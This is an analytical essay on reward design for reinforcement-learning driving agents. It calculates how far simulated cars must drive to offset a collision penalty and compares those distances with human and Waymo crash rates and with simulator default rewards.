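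The algebra is short. Suppose that a car earns r per step and crashes with probability q at each step, ending the episode. Its value W must satisfy

W = r − qC + (1 − q)γW

which gives

W = (r − qC) / (1 − γ(1 − q))

The denominator is positive, so W is above zero exactly when r is greater than qC. If parking scores zero, driving is better whenever q is below r/C, and neither γ nor the forfeited reward affects that threshold. For a reward per metre, the threshold corresponds to the break-even distance C/r from the previous section, which is 10 kilometres in the running example. For the reward that Toromanoff and colleagues used, r and C are both 1, so driving beats parking unless the car crashes on every step. An effective crash penalty of 100 can discourage a risky overtaking manoeuvre, but it can't make parking better than driving, even for a car that drives very badly.

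This result assumes that the risk is the same throughout the drive. If the danger lies far ahead, discounting makes setting off look better than it should. In the running example with a penalty of 100, the car that crashes halfway scores −75 without discounting, well below the parked car. At 10 metres per second the crash comes after 2,500 steps, so discounting multiplies the penalty by 0.99 to the power of 2,500, or about one hundred-billionth. The trip that ends in a crash and the completed trip then both score about 1 point, more than staying parked. The car can still brake when the danger is close, but the discounted reward gives it almost no reason to avoid a route with a stretch four minutes ahead that it can't drive safely.

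### The length of a time step

At ten steps a second, a reward of 1 point per step amounts to 10 points a second, so a one-off collision penalty of 1 point cancels the reward from 0.1 seconds of driving. If the designer halves the step to 0.05 seconds and changes nothing else, the reward doubles to 20 points a second and the same penalty cancels only 0.05 seconds' worth, which halves its relative weight. A reward per metre avoids this problem because the car covers half as many metres in each shorter step.

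The discount factor also applies per step. Keeping γ at 0.99 after halving the time step shortens the horizon from 10 seconds to 5. In the reward that Toromanoff and colleagues used, this reduces the effective crash penalty from 10 seconds of driving to 5. Replacing γ with its square root, about 0.995, keeps the effective penalty at about 10 seconds, but only because forfeited reward makes up nearly all of it. The explicit penalty C still loses half its weight relative to the driving reward, and restoring it requires either doubling C or halving the reward per step.

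Published discount factors are hard to compare for the same reason. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used 0.99, counting one whose first author wasn't certain of the value. That gives a horizon of about 100 decisions, but the time between decisions varies widely. The horizon is 3.3 seconds for a program that plays a racing game at 30 frames a second, 40 seconds for one that chooses an action every 0.4 seconds at a roundabout, and 200 seconds for one that makes a highway decision every two seconds.

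For one of the ten papers, even the first author didn't know how much simulated time a step represented. Its reward function gives up to 1 point per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision. The penalty equals the maximum speed reward for a third of a second of driving if there are 30 steps a second, as Knox and colleagues assumed, or for ten seconds if a step lasts one second.

### Ending the episode or carrying on

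If the car carries on after a collision, it loses only the reward it misses while recovering. Honda and colleagues work this out for cars a tenth of normal size, which a separate controller steers back onto the track after each crash. With τ steps of recovery and no reward during them, the price becomes

C + γ(1 − γ^τ)V

If the car recovers instantly, the total loss from a crash is only C, and if recovery takes very long, the loss approaches C + γV. At 20 steps a second and an illustrative γ of 0.99, a three-second recovery loses about 45 per cent of the future reward, and a one-second recovery about 18 per cent. The standard target deducts all of it regardless of recovery time. Honda and colleagues call the excess deduction a "hidden collision penalty" because it appears nowhere in the reward, and it grows as recovery gets faster. When they replaced the standard target with one that accounts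 for the actual recovery time, their cars learned to drive substantially faster, both in simulation and on a real track.

Their correction suits a toy car that bounces off a hose and drives on. A serious crash in a full-size car can take an hour or more to sort out, and at γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, an hour's delay reduces the value of future reward to almost nothing. The standard target is then about right for the time the car itself loses. But γV measures only that loss. It is the same for a scraped bumper and an injured pedestrian, and it is lower in slow traffic, where a car rewarded for speed has less future reward to lose. C has to include the harm to other people if that harm is to count.

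If a simulator neither ends the episode nor stops the car after a collision, the designer may penalize every further collision or every further step of contact. CIRL ends the episode after a collision, but when the car overlaps the sidewalk, it subtracts 100 points at each step and lets the drive continue. Four steps on the sidewalk lose 344 discounted points, more than the 325 lost for hitting a pedestrian when following a lane. A car that swerved onto an empty sidewalk for 0.4 seconds to avoid a pedestrian would therefore score lower than one that drove straight and hit them.

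Repeated penalties also affect learning. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) let simulated cars continue after collisions and penalized them for each one. They warn that this can teach cars to freeze early in training, when they crash far more often than they reach a goal. Removing crashed cars without an explicit penalty avoids the problem, and the effective crash penalty is then γV alone.

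Ending an episode tells the algorithm that no more reward follows and moves the car to a new starting point, and designers can separate these two functions. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does so for small robots that learn to reach a goal among obstacles. Each collision subtracted 10 points and counted as terminal in the learning target, so the total loss from a crash was still C + γV, but the robot stayed in the same scene until it reached a set number of collisions. Robots trained with a limit of two reached the goal without a collision in 96 per cent of test runs in the training environment and 80 per cent in an unfamiliar one, compared with 93 and 74 per cent for robots trained with immediate resets. These figures are averages over ten training runs per method. A designer can therefore let a car continue practising after a crash without reducing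 the loss it incurs for crashing.

If the algorithm treats running out of time as a true ending, a slow car loses γV just as a crashed one does, and the two outcomes differ only by C. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that confusing time limits with true endings biases value estimates. Knox and colleagues suspect that most of the driving papers handled this correctly, but they rarely had the information to check.

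The share of collisions in the training data can also change how a car drives, much as a change in the penalty would, although the formula has no term for it. *Optimizing Trajectories for Highway Driving with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes cars that learned from fixed sets of recorded driving, with varying shares of steps that ended in a collision or off the road. With no such steps in the data, the car never learned to avoid collisions and crashed after about five seconds. Results were best when these steps made up about 30 per cent of the data. With many more, the car became cautious and slow.

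## Choosing a human crash rate to compare with

The running example's reward, which breaks even at 10 kilometres per collision, sounds reckless, and how reckless depends on which human crash rate we compare it with. An American car has a crash of some kind about every 80,000 kilometres and a police-reported crash about every 490,000 kilometres. One person dies for roughly every 142 million kilometres of driving.

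### Which events to count

The most complete count comes from cars fitted with cameras and motion sensors. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) uses a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers over 30 million miles. Weighted to match the ages of drivers nationwide, the rate was 20.2 crashes per million miles, or one every 80,000 kilometres. This includes low-speed bumps that did no damage.

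Police records miss most of these. The safety data page of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives national totals for 2022 of 5.9 million police-reported crashes, 10.5 million crashed vehicles and 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The vehicle rate is the one to compare with a reward, which penalises a single car for each collision it has. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then hit each other, each driver has had a crash in 100 miles, although there was only one crash in 200 miles of driving. Using the crash rate instead makes human drivers look almost twice as safe. Goodall compares the 20.2 with a police-reported rate of about 2.1 for 2018, but the 2.1 appears to count crashes. Counting crashed vehicles reduces the gap from about tenfold to about sixfold.

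The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, also estimates that people don't report 60 per cent of damage-only crashes and 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Dividing each reported rate by the share of crashes that people do report multiplies the damage-only rate by 2.5 and the injury rate by about 1.5. In the counts from Tefft (2017), *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths in Relation to Driver Age*, published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 28 per cent of drivers in police-reported crashes were in one that injured someone. With that mix, the corrected total is 7.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

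| Event, United States | Rate per million miles | Kilometres per event |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash that in-car sensors record | 20.2 | 80,000 |
| Any crash, police-reported or estimated unreported | 7.3 | 220,000 |
| Police-reported crash | 3.3 | 490,000 |
| Injury crash, with estimated unreported ones | 1.35 | 1.2 million |
| Police-reported injury crash | 0.92 | 1.75 million |
| Death (2018) | 0.0113 | 142 million |

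The corrected rows are rough estimates. Waymo's page gives the unreported share of damage-only crashes as 60 per cent in one place and 69.7 per cent in another, and using the higher share would lower the 220,000 kilometres to about 176,000. Goodall also notes that earlier NHTSA estimates relied on telephone surveys, in which people may forget minor crashes.

Distances per event are also easy to misread because the differences between them, unlike the ratios, are mostly not meaningful. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles between crashes halves the number of crashes, but the same 250,000-mile gain from 750,000 to 1 million removes only a quarter of them.

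### Whose driving

Knox and colleagues compared published rewards with three kinds of human driver, using police-reported crashes. The crash rates for two of them come from Tefft, who divided each age group's crashes in 2014 and 2015 by survey estimates of the miles it drove. Knox and colleagues chose 50–60-year-olds, who drove the most kilometres per collision, and 16–17-year-olds, who drove the fewest.

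| Driver's age | Km per police-reported crash | Km per injury crash | Km per fatal crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 | 112,000 | 446,000 | 43 million |
| 50–59 | 511,000 | 1.8 million | 129 million |
| 60–69 | 668,000 | 2.4 million | 155 million |
| 80 and over | 373,000 | 1.2 million | 42 million |

The safest group in Tefft's data is actually drivers aged 60–69, but correcting this error changes the top benchmark by a factor of only 1.3. The choice between counting all crashes and only fatal ones matters more, and can even change which drivers rank as safer. Per kilometre, people over 80 crash less than a third as often as 16–17-year-olds but have slightly more fatal crashes, largely because older people are more likely to die in a crash.

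The third driver is a drunk 16–17-year-old, whose crash rate nobody had measured directly. Knox and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the teenage crash rate by 37, the relative risk for drivers with a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.08 per cent, which they took from *The relationship between blood alcohol concentration (BAC), age, and crash risk* (Peck and colleagues, 2008). That gives about 53,000 crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 3,000 kilometres. Knox and colleagues write that the strictest reward they scored, with a break-even distance of 1.02 kilometres, would accept a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as this teenager. The published inputs give a ratio nearer 3,000. The comparison may have mistakenly treated the teenager's 1,887 miles between crashes as kilometres.

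Multiplying by 37 is the weakest step in the estimate, because Knox and colleagues don't say whether the 37 compares drunk teenagers with sober teenagers or with sober adults. The step is correct only if the comparison is with sober teenagers. If it is with sober adults, the 37 already includes the extra risk of being young, and applying it to the teenage rate counts that risk twice. Starting from the rate for 50–59-year-olds instead would give about 14,000 kilometres per crash.

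On the other hand, the 37 is too low for a teenager if it is an average over all ages. Peck and colleagues reanalysed data from Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale and found that alcohol raises the crash risk of drivers under 21 by more than the separate effects of age and alcohol would predict.

*Epidemiology and Consequences of Drinking and Driving* puts the risk of a fatal crash at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 per cent at least 11 times higher than for sober drivers in general, and 52 times higher for males aged 16 to 20 than for sober drivers of the same age. If those ratios held for all crashes, which is doubtful, a drunk teenager would crash every 10,000 kilometres by the first ratio or every 2,200 by the second. The estimate stays in the thousands of kilometres under any of these assumptions, but it is no more precise than that.

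Knox and colleagues call their human figures "very rough bounds" on how much crash risk American society accepts. They reason that a crash every 112,000 kilometres must be tolerable because the law lets 16–17-year-olds drive, and that a crash every 3,000 kilometres must not be because the law forbids drunk driving. This inference is loose, since the law may let teenagers drive partly because everyone has to learn at some point, and a ban on drunk driving is easy to justify when the driver could have taken a taxi.

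It does, however, correctly treat the crash rates as bounds on a break-even distance, not as the distance itself. Drivers who crash once every 490,000 kilometres and still choose to drive must have a break-even distance below that, possibly far below. A reward that breaks even at 100,000 kilometres is therefore not necessarily more tolerant of crashes than human drivers are.

The average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so some people would prefer a stricter standard. Goodall estimates that a "model" driver, who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious, has 13.5 crashes per million miles, or one every 119,000 kilometres. That is a third lower than the average of 20.2 per million miles. Nearly all of the difference comes from attention. Excluding only drunk driving lowers the average to 20.1.

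### Driverless cars as a second yardstick

A reward can also be compared with the crash record of driverless taxis, which now cover large distances on public roads. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. The researchers took federal reports of automated-vehicle crashes, kept those that a person would typically have reported to the police, and compared them with human driving in the same places and years. Carrier Management (2026) gives Waymo's count as 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. Waymo's own figures are newer and cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

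| Event | Human benchmark, km per event | Waymo, km per event |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash (IIHS, 2021–2024) | 396,000 | 1.26 million |
| Crash with any reported injury (Waymo) | 427,000 | 2.4 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 1.0 million | 5.5 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death (Waymo) | 7.7 million | about 145 million |

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate used for the top row, 4.06 crashes per million miles. The last figure for Waymo is based on only about three crashes, so one more or one fewer would change it substantially.

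The two human benchmarks at the top of the table are almost equal, although injury crashes should be much rarer than police-reportable ones. This is because Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, adds the 32 per cent correction for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Denser areas generally have higher crash rates. The resulting human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, nearly three times the corrected national rate in the earlier table. These adjustments are reasonable for judging a city taxi, but Waymo's advantage would be much smaller against the national rate.

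Location alone changes the human crash rate more than threefold. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have an injury crash every 825,000 kilometres in Phoenix and every 240,000 in San Francisco. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the driverless cars' rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent below it in San Francisco and 4 per cent above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

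The fleet figures call for caution. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study. They also often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are there to get hurt. Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars, so part of the gap may come from automatic emergency braking rather than better driving decisions. Still, IIHS counted fewer crashes for Waymo without relying on the company's own analysis, so it is hard to dismiss the advantage entirely.

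Waymo's fleet has not yet driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths. At the national average of 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect human drivers to cause about three deaths over the same distance. Goodall's earlier paper, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), cites a calculation that a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 99 per cent confidence that it has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers.

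### Simulator contacts and police reports

A typical simulator counts any contact as a collision, but police reports leave out most scrapes. The same mismatch affects driverless fleets, because a federal order requires their operators to report even minor contacts. Infobae cites 797 reported Waymo crashes in six months under that rule. Interpreting that number requires the distance driven and a count of the same kinds of events for human drivers. Waymo estimates that in 41 per cent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour.

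IIHS judged that only 22 per cent of 736 public-road crashes of automated vehicles were likely to be police-reportable. If that share held for Waymo's driverless cars, their 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles would imply about 5.8 reported contacts per million miles. Comparing all those contacts with the human police-reported rate of 4.06 would make the fleet look 43 per cent worse than human drivers, whereas comparing only its police-reportable crashes makes it look 68 per cent better. Compared with the 20.2 crashes per million miles that in-car sensors record for human drivers, the rate of 5.8 would be about 71 per cent better, though the roads differ.

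The reward in the running example accepts one crash every 10 kilometres. Human drivers go 8,000 times as far between crashes if any event that sensors record counts as a crash, and 49,000 times as far if only police-reported crashes count. They go 175,000 times as far between police-reported injury crashes and 14 million times as far between deaths.

For a reward with one penalty for every contact, the sensor-based rate is the closest match. Knox and colleagues used police-reported crashes, which makes rewards look about six times more tolerant of crashes than the sensor-based rate would. A reward that breaks even at 1 kilometre per crash accepts crashes far more often than human drivers have them under either rate, but the choice would matter for a reward within a factor of ten of human driving.

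Some rewards should be compared with the human rate for a specific type of crash. All collisions in LeTS-Drive are with pedestrians, so the rates for scraped bumpers and for police-reported crashes in general are a poor match. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93 crashes that injured pedestrians over the distance its fleet covered, or one every 4.7 million kilometres. This rate is also an imperfect match, because most of those kilometres have few pedestrians, while the planner in LeTS-Drive always drives through a crowd. A better comparison would be how often human drivers hit someone per crossing of the same crowd.

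## What ten published rewards accept

Of the nine published rewards that Knox and colleagues could score, the two strictest are the left-turn reward, which breaks even at about 0.11 kilometres per collision, and the LeTS-Drive reward, which breaks even at about 1.02. Under the other seven, a car that crashes halfway to its destination earns more than one that stays parked.

### How the survey worked

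Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen were all they could find in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, and the other six came from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They picked ten of the 19 for close study, a choice they call arbitrary, and tried to reconstruct the whole training task behind each one.

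Nine of the ten papers left out details such as discount factors, time limits and units, but the researchers supplied most of them when asked. One paper's first author did not know how long a time step lasted and had no access to the route length, so Knox and colleagues assumed a 1-kilometre route. Their appendix sets out all ten rewards in one format and lists the assumptions behind each return, so anyone can redo the calculations.

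Five of the ten papers describe cars trained in the CARLA simulator. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced the simulator in *CARLA* and trained a car with the reward described at the start. Liang and colleagues (CIRL) and Toromanoff and colleagues wrote their own rewards. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) taught a car to get through a roundabout. J. Wang, Y. Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a program that chooses manoeuvres, such as speeding up, and leaves the exact path to a separate planner.

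Outside CARLA, Min, Kim and Huh (2019) trained a car to overtake on a highway, and Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018) trained one in a racing game. With the left-turn paper and LeTS-Drive, that makes nine papers. The tenth, by Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2019), has a reward for keeping to a desired speed and a deduction of 0.01 for each lane change. Collisions appear to be impossible in its task, so Knox and colleagues had no crash to score.

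### Seven rewards that score a crash above a parked car

The returns below are those of Knox and colleagues, without discounting.

| Reward | Route | Crash halfway | Parked car | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 1 km | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Chen and colleagues | 125 m | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA | 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Min and colleagues | 1 km | 673.9 | 0 | 1,367.9 |
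| CIRL | 1 km | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| J. Wang and colleagues | 1 km | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Jaritz and colleagues (racing game) | 9.87 km | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

The table corrects the value of Min's completed trip, which Knox and colleagues print as 1,357.9. That is exactly 10 points less than their own assumptions give, probably because they deducted the 10-point collision penalty from a trip without a collision.

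The parked car's score differs from zero in three rows. Toromanoff's reward gives a stationary car a quarter of a point per step when the desired speed is 30 km/h, and Knox and colleagues let it stand for ten seconds before the simulator ends the drive. Chen's reward deducts 0.1 points per step, which totals 50 over the time limit. J. Wang's reward deducts points for every second the car spends below the desired speed, and another 50 when time runs out, the same as for a collision.

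In all seven rows, the completed trip scores highest, so a car that could drive without ever crashing would do best by doing so under any of these rewards. The wrong order matters when some risk is unavoidable, as it is for any real driver and for a program halfway through training. Setting off then scores higher than not setting off, even if the car is certain to crash on the way.

All nine rewards, including the two with the right order, accept driving far less safe than human driving. Even the strictest, LeTS-Drive, would accept a driver who crashes 2,000 to 3,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk 16–17-year-old does.

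### How far a car must drive to earn back a crash

Knox and colleagues give no distance per collision for the seven. The distances below come from the C/r shortcut, using the survey's assumptions about speed and what happens in a crash.

| Reward | Points lost in a crash | Points per km | Distance worth one collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 1 | 1,200 | 0.8 m |
| Chen and colleagues | 11 | 9,800 | 1.1 m |
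| CARLA | 2 | 1,000 | 2 m |
| Min and colleagues | 10 | 1,368 | 7 m |
| CIRL | 1,100 | 36,000 | 31 m |
| J. Wang and colleagues | 50, plus a lost bonus of 100 | 450 | 111 m, or 334 m with the bonus |
| Jaritz and colleagues (racing game) | 0 | 108,000 | 0 m |

A car covers any of the first five distances in under two seconds at the speeds Knox and colleagues assumed. The rates are so low mainly because the designers give points for speed or progress ten or more times a second but subtract the collision penalty only once. Chen's car, for example, earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second at its best speed of 5 metres per second, so it makes up the 10-point collision penalty by the third step.

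Several of the collision figures include penalties other than the one for the collision. In Chen's reward, 1 of the 11 points is for leaving the lane. For CIRL, Knox and colleagues assume that the crashing car spends a second in the opposite lane, which subtracts 100 points at each of ten steps. The collision itself subtracts 100 points, so without the lane penalty one collision cancels the reward for about 3 metres of progress. Hitting a tree or a pole subtracts 50 points, or the reward for about 1.4 metres.

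Their assumption that the CIRL car drives at 60 km/h, well above the speeds at which its reward stops rising, matters little here. Below the cap, the reward per step is the speed in km/h, so the car earns 36 points per metre at any of those speeds. The figure would still be 3 metres for a car that kept to 25 km/h.

In the CARLA reward, the 2 metres come entirely from the 2-point penalty for ending up in the wrong lane. The reward also has a damage term with a weight of 0.00002. Knox and colleagues assume damage ranges from 0 to 1, so a wreck would cancel out the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

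That scale is doubtful. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give a range of 0 to 1 for overlap with the sidewalk and with the opposite lane, but none for damage. CARLA's documentation describes the collision reading as a running total in which each impact counts in proportion to its impulse (change in momentum). A 1,500-kilogram car that stops dead from 60 km/h has an impulse of about 25,000 kg·m/s. Multiplied by the weight, that gives a penalty of half a point, equal to the reward for driving half a metre. The graphics engine under CARLA measures length in centimetres by default, and in those units the penalty for the same crash would be 50 points, or 50 metres of driving.

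With either unit, a car that crashes on a 1-kilometre route still scores higher than a parked car, because the crash penalty would have to be about 500 points to reverse that order. But the rate for the most widely used simulator in the survey could be anywhere from 2 to about 50 metres. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report that their trained car hit pedestrians far less often than it hit cars or walls, and they suggest that the large negative reward for hitting pedestrians could explain this. However, the printed formula has no separate term for pedestrians, and a pedestrian, being light, would produce a smaller impulse than a wall. The reward in the training code may have differed from the one in the paper.

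J. Wang's reward gives 100 points for arriving, so a crash forfeits that bonus on top of a direct 50-point penalty. The penalty alone is worth 111 metres of progress. With the lost bonus, the total is 334 metres, ten times the CIRL figure.

It is less clear what those metres measure, because almost all of the 450 points per kilometre come from a term for keeping clear of other cars, which gives 7.5 points a second on an empty road. The term meant to reward distance contributes slightly less than zero. The program also chooses its own desired speed, so it can collect more clearance points per kilometre by choosing a low speed and keeping to it. At 30 km/h it would earn about 900 points per kilometre, and the collision penalty would equal the points from only about 56 metres. The penalty is better stated in time, as about 7 seconds of driving on an empty road, or 20 seconds with the bonus.

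**The racing game.** Jaritz's reward is the car's speed along the road, with deductions in some versions for drifting from the centre. It has no collision penalty, though a run ends if the car leaves the road or stops making progress. Knox and colleagues point out that real-world safety standards don't apply to a game. The reward reasonably describes what a racing player wants, so it would be unfair to count it as evidence of how researchers value road crashes. Without it, six of eight rewards rank the crash above the parked car.

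### Weights tuned by trial and error

Eight of the ten teams told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. The survey has no account from the teams behind CIRL and the racing game.

Trial and error alone doesn't explain the wrong order, since the left-turn and LeTS-Drive teams also used it and got the order right, but it explains why nobody noticed. Knox and colleagues found no obvious loopholes in the driving papers, such as cars circling to collect progress points, and they think this is because a designer who saw one would have changed the reward. A reward that gives too little for avoiding crashes is harder to spot, because the car only crashes now and then and its designer can blame imperfect learning.

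A penalty that is too high, on the other hand, is obvious at once because the car doesn't move. This probably pushes tuned penalties down, though none of the correspondence reported in the survey settles the question.

Knox and colleagues object to tuning the reward this way on several grounds:

- The reward defines the problem, and adjusting a problem to suit one attempted solution makes success easier to reach without making the solution better.
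- The tuned weights may fit only the conditions of the tuning runs. Designers probably train for longer once they have settled on a reward, and nobody has checked what the weights do then.
- If a team tunes the reward while using one learning algorithm and then compares several, that algorithm has an unfair advantage.

Knox and colleagues accept tuning in two situations. A designer may tune hints that the paper clearly separates from the true reward, and may revise the true reward itself if watching a trained car has changed the designer's idea of what good driving is. The second situation would cover raising a collision penalty because the car made someone realise how bad a low-speed bump can be, but not lowering it because the car wouldn't start moving.

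Tuning also weakens the link between the printed weights and anyone's judgement. The teams watched cars that had learned from discounted rewards in drives that mostly ended at a crash, so they were adjusting the effective penalty, which in Toromanoff's case is a hundred times the printed one. Whoever wrote down −1 may never have thought of it as the full penalty for hitting someone. The same 1-point deduction applies when the car strays 2 metres from its path or runs a red light, which suggests that it was a general signal of failure.

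### Do the assumptions change the result?

Knox and colleagues expected their qualitative results to hold under other assumptions, which is easy to check for the wrong order that the seven rewards give.

The survey assumed a route length of 1 kilometre for five of the seven rewards, and some of those lengths are guesses. A shorter route gives the car less time to collect points before it crashes, but the ranking holds even on much shorter routes. With the other assumptions unchanged, the crash outscores the parked car on any CIRL route longer than about 61 metres, any Toromanoff route longer than 43 metres and any Min route longer than 15 metres. For CARLA, the threshold is at most 4 metres with the survey's damage scale and about 100 metres with the harshest reading of the damage term.

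Chen's and J. Wang's rewards score the crash above the parked car at any length, because the parked car loses so many points by waiting. A car left at home should arguably score zero, as it does under the other rewards, and the thresholds would then be about 2 metres for Chen and 220 metres for J. Wang. J. Wang's is the only one of the seven rewards that a plausible choice of route could move to the other group.

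The survey assumes that each car drives almost ideally before the crash, which raises its points per kilometre. For Toromanoff's reward to rank the parked car first on a 1-kilometre route, the average reward per step would have to fall from 1 to about 0.04, and a car driving that badly would make hardly any progress.

Min's figure of 7 metres assumes 30 steps a second. If a step lasted a full second, one collision would be worth about 200 metres. On a 1-kilometre route, crashing would still score higher than staying at home unless steps lasted nearly 3 seconds. The distance for this reward is therefore very uncertain, but the reward clearly belongs among the seven.

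A more serious objection is that the comparison counts shaping, which is meant as a hint to the learner, as part of what the reward values. Knox and colleagues judge that eight of the ten rewards contain shaping, including all seven with the wrong order. They list the two with the right order, for the left turn and LeTS-Drive, as unshaped, though they don't remark on this pattern. It probably arises because the two unshaped rewards give nothing positive before arrival and deduct points for time, so a car that crashes halfway has collected nothing to offset the crash penalty.

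The designers of the seven rewards may therefore have meant the points per metre only as hints, but such points still change which policy is best, as the potential-based test showed earlier.

The objection does affect the distances. The CARLA figure of 2 metres and ten-elevenths of the CIRL figure come from lane penalties, which Knox and colleagues themselves class as shaping. Without shaping terms in the crash penalty, the CIRL figure falls to 3 metres and the CARLA figure to the distance set by its damage term.

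The ten papers are academic simulator studies from 2017 to 2020. Knox and colleagues also looked over nine other papers and expected a similar share to have the wrong order, but they did no calculations for those nine. The survey therefore can't show what companies use in their own vehicles, or what a random sample of driving papers would contain. Knox and colleagues write that they "do not seek to condemn the past efforts we review", which they consider excellent in many ways.

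### Rewards and reviews since the survey

Later rewards better test whether the pattern was limited to those ten papers. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up paper by Chen that Knox and colleagues did not score, deducts 200 points for a collision instead of 10. The reward at each step is again the car's speed in metres per second minus 0.1, and the desired speed is 8 metres per second. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the penalty for one collision cancels the reward from about 20 metres of driving at that speed.

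So a penalty 20 times as high raised the distance that offsets a crash from about 1 metre to about 20, and a car that crashes halfway along a 50-metre street still scores higher than one that stays at home and scores zero. The same reward deducts 10 points for every step above the desired speed, so two seconds at slightly over 8 metres per second lose as many points as a collision.

The same shortcut gives about 3.3 metres for the 2024 self-learning reward described earlier, which is in the same range. Two examples are too few to tell how common such rates are now, but the problem continued after the surveyed papers.

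Reviewers have accepted the criticism more readily than the method. Abouelazm and colleagues agree that researchers put too little effort into designing rewards and that combining conflicting objectives is the hard part. They add that the right balance depends on context, such as the region, the weather and whether the car is in a city. If they are right, a single distance per collision is too coarse even as a target, because a distance that suits an empty highway could be far too short outside a school.

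*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) proposes a reward with an explicit risk term, so that a car loses points for dangerous situations as well as for contact. In simulated traffic at half the maximum density tested, the collision rate fell from 42.5 per cent with the simplest version of the reward to 35.5 per cent with a fuller one. The survey asked for this kind of improvement, but collision rates measure how trained cars drove, not how many metres the reward trades for a crash. A car that still collides this often is also far from the point where that trade-off would be the main limit on its safety.

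Independent recalculations of the seven rewards and published rebuttals from the surveyed teams are hard to find. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving (Abstract Reprint)* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2024) reprints the abstract for the 2024 AAAI conference without new data. The numbers therefore rest on one team's reading of ten papers, checked against what the original researchers remembered. The arithmetic has small errors for Min's completed trip and LeTS-Drive's crash, and the scale used for CARLA's damage is questionable, but none of these problems changes which rewards score the crash above the parked car.

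## Auditing simulator defaults and self-play rewards

Driving simulators usually come with a default reward that researchers can train on unchanged, so one person's choice of weight can end up in many projects. Newer work also relies heavily on self-play, in which copies of one program drive many of the cars in a scene and learn from interacting with each other. None of the sources below states how much driving would offset a collision under its reward. The weights come from the sources, while the distances, scores and probabilities are calculated here using the methods of the earlier sections.

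### Default rewards in two simulators

MetaDrive is an open-source simulator that can replay recorded traffic. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the default reward gives 10 points for arriving and subtracts 5 for leaving the road or hitting a vehicle. These amounts replace the reward the car would otherwise earn on the last step. On every other step, the car earns a driving term with a weight of 1 and a speed term with a weight of 0.1, measured against a top speed of 80 km/h.

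If the driving term counts metres gained along the lane and a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the car earns about 1.05 points per metre. The collision penalty then cancels just under 5 metres of driving, or 14 metres when the lost arrival bonus is included. On any route longer than about 10 metres, a car that crashes halfway scores higher than a parked one.

The driving term is uncertain, but the speed term alone sets an upper limit on the distance a car must drive to offset the 5-point penalty. At 80 km/h, the speed term gives 1 point a second, so offsetting the penalty takes 5 seconds, or 111 metres. The distance is the same at any speed because a slower car earns less per second but takes proportionally longer to cover each metre. Any positive driving term shortens the distance.

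The Farama Foundation's current published settings for the second simulator, highway-env, subtract 1 point for a collision and give up to 0.4 for speed and 0.1 for driving in the right-hand lane. The speed reward rises from zero at 20 metres per second to its maximum at 30. An episode lasts 40 seconds, with one decision a second. Taken at face value, these settings let the car earn at most 0.5 points a second, so a collision cancels 2 seconds of driving at 30 metres per second, or 60 metres.

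The default settings also rescale these rewards before the learning algorithm receives them. In a 2024 copy of the code from the Farama Foundation, a step reward of −1 becomes 0 and a reward of 0.5 becomes 1, which means that every step reward is multiplied by two-thirds and then increased by two-thirds of a point. The following comparison of three cars in the right-hand lane assumes that a crash ends the episode.

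| Drive | Without rescaling | With default rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds at 30 m/s | 20 | 40 |
| Crash after 20 seconds | 9 | 20 |
| Parked for 40 seconds | 4 | 29.3 |

The rescaling reverses the order of the last two rows. The parked car then scores higher than the car that crashes, because it collects the extra two-thirds of a point for twice as long.

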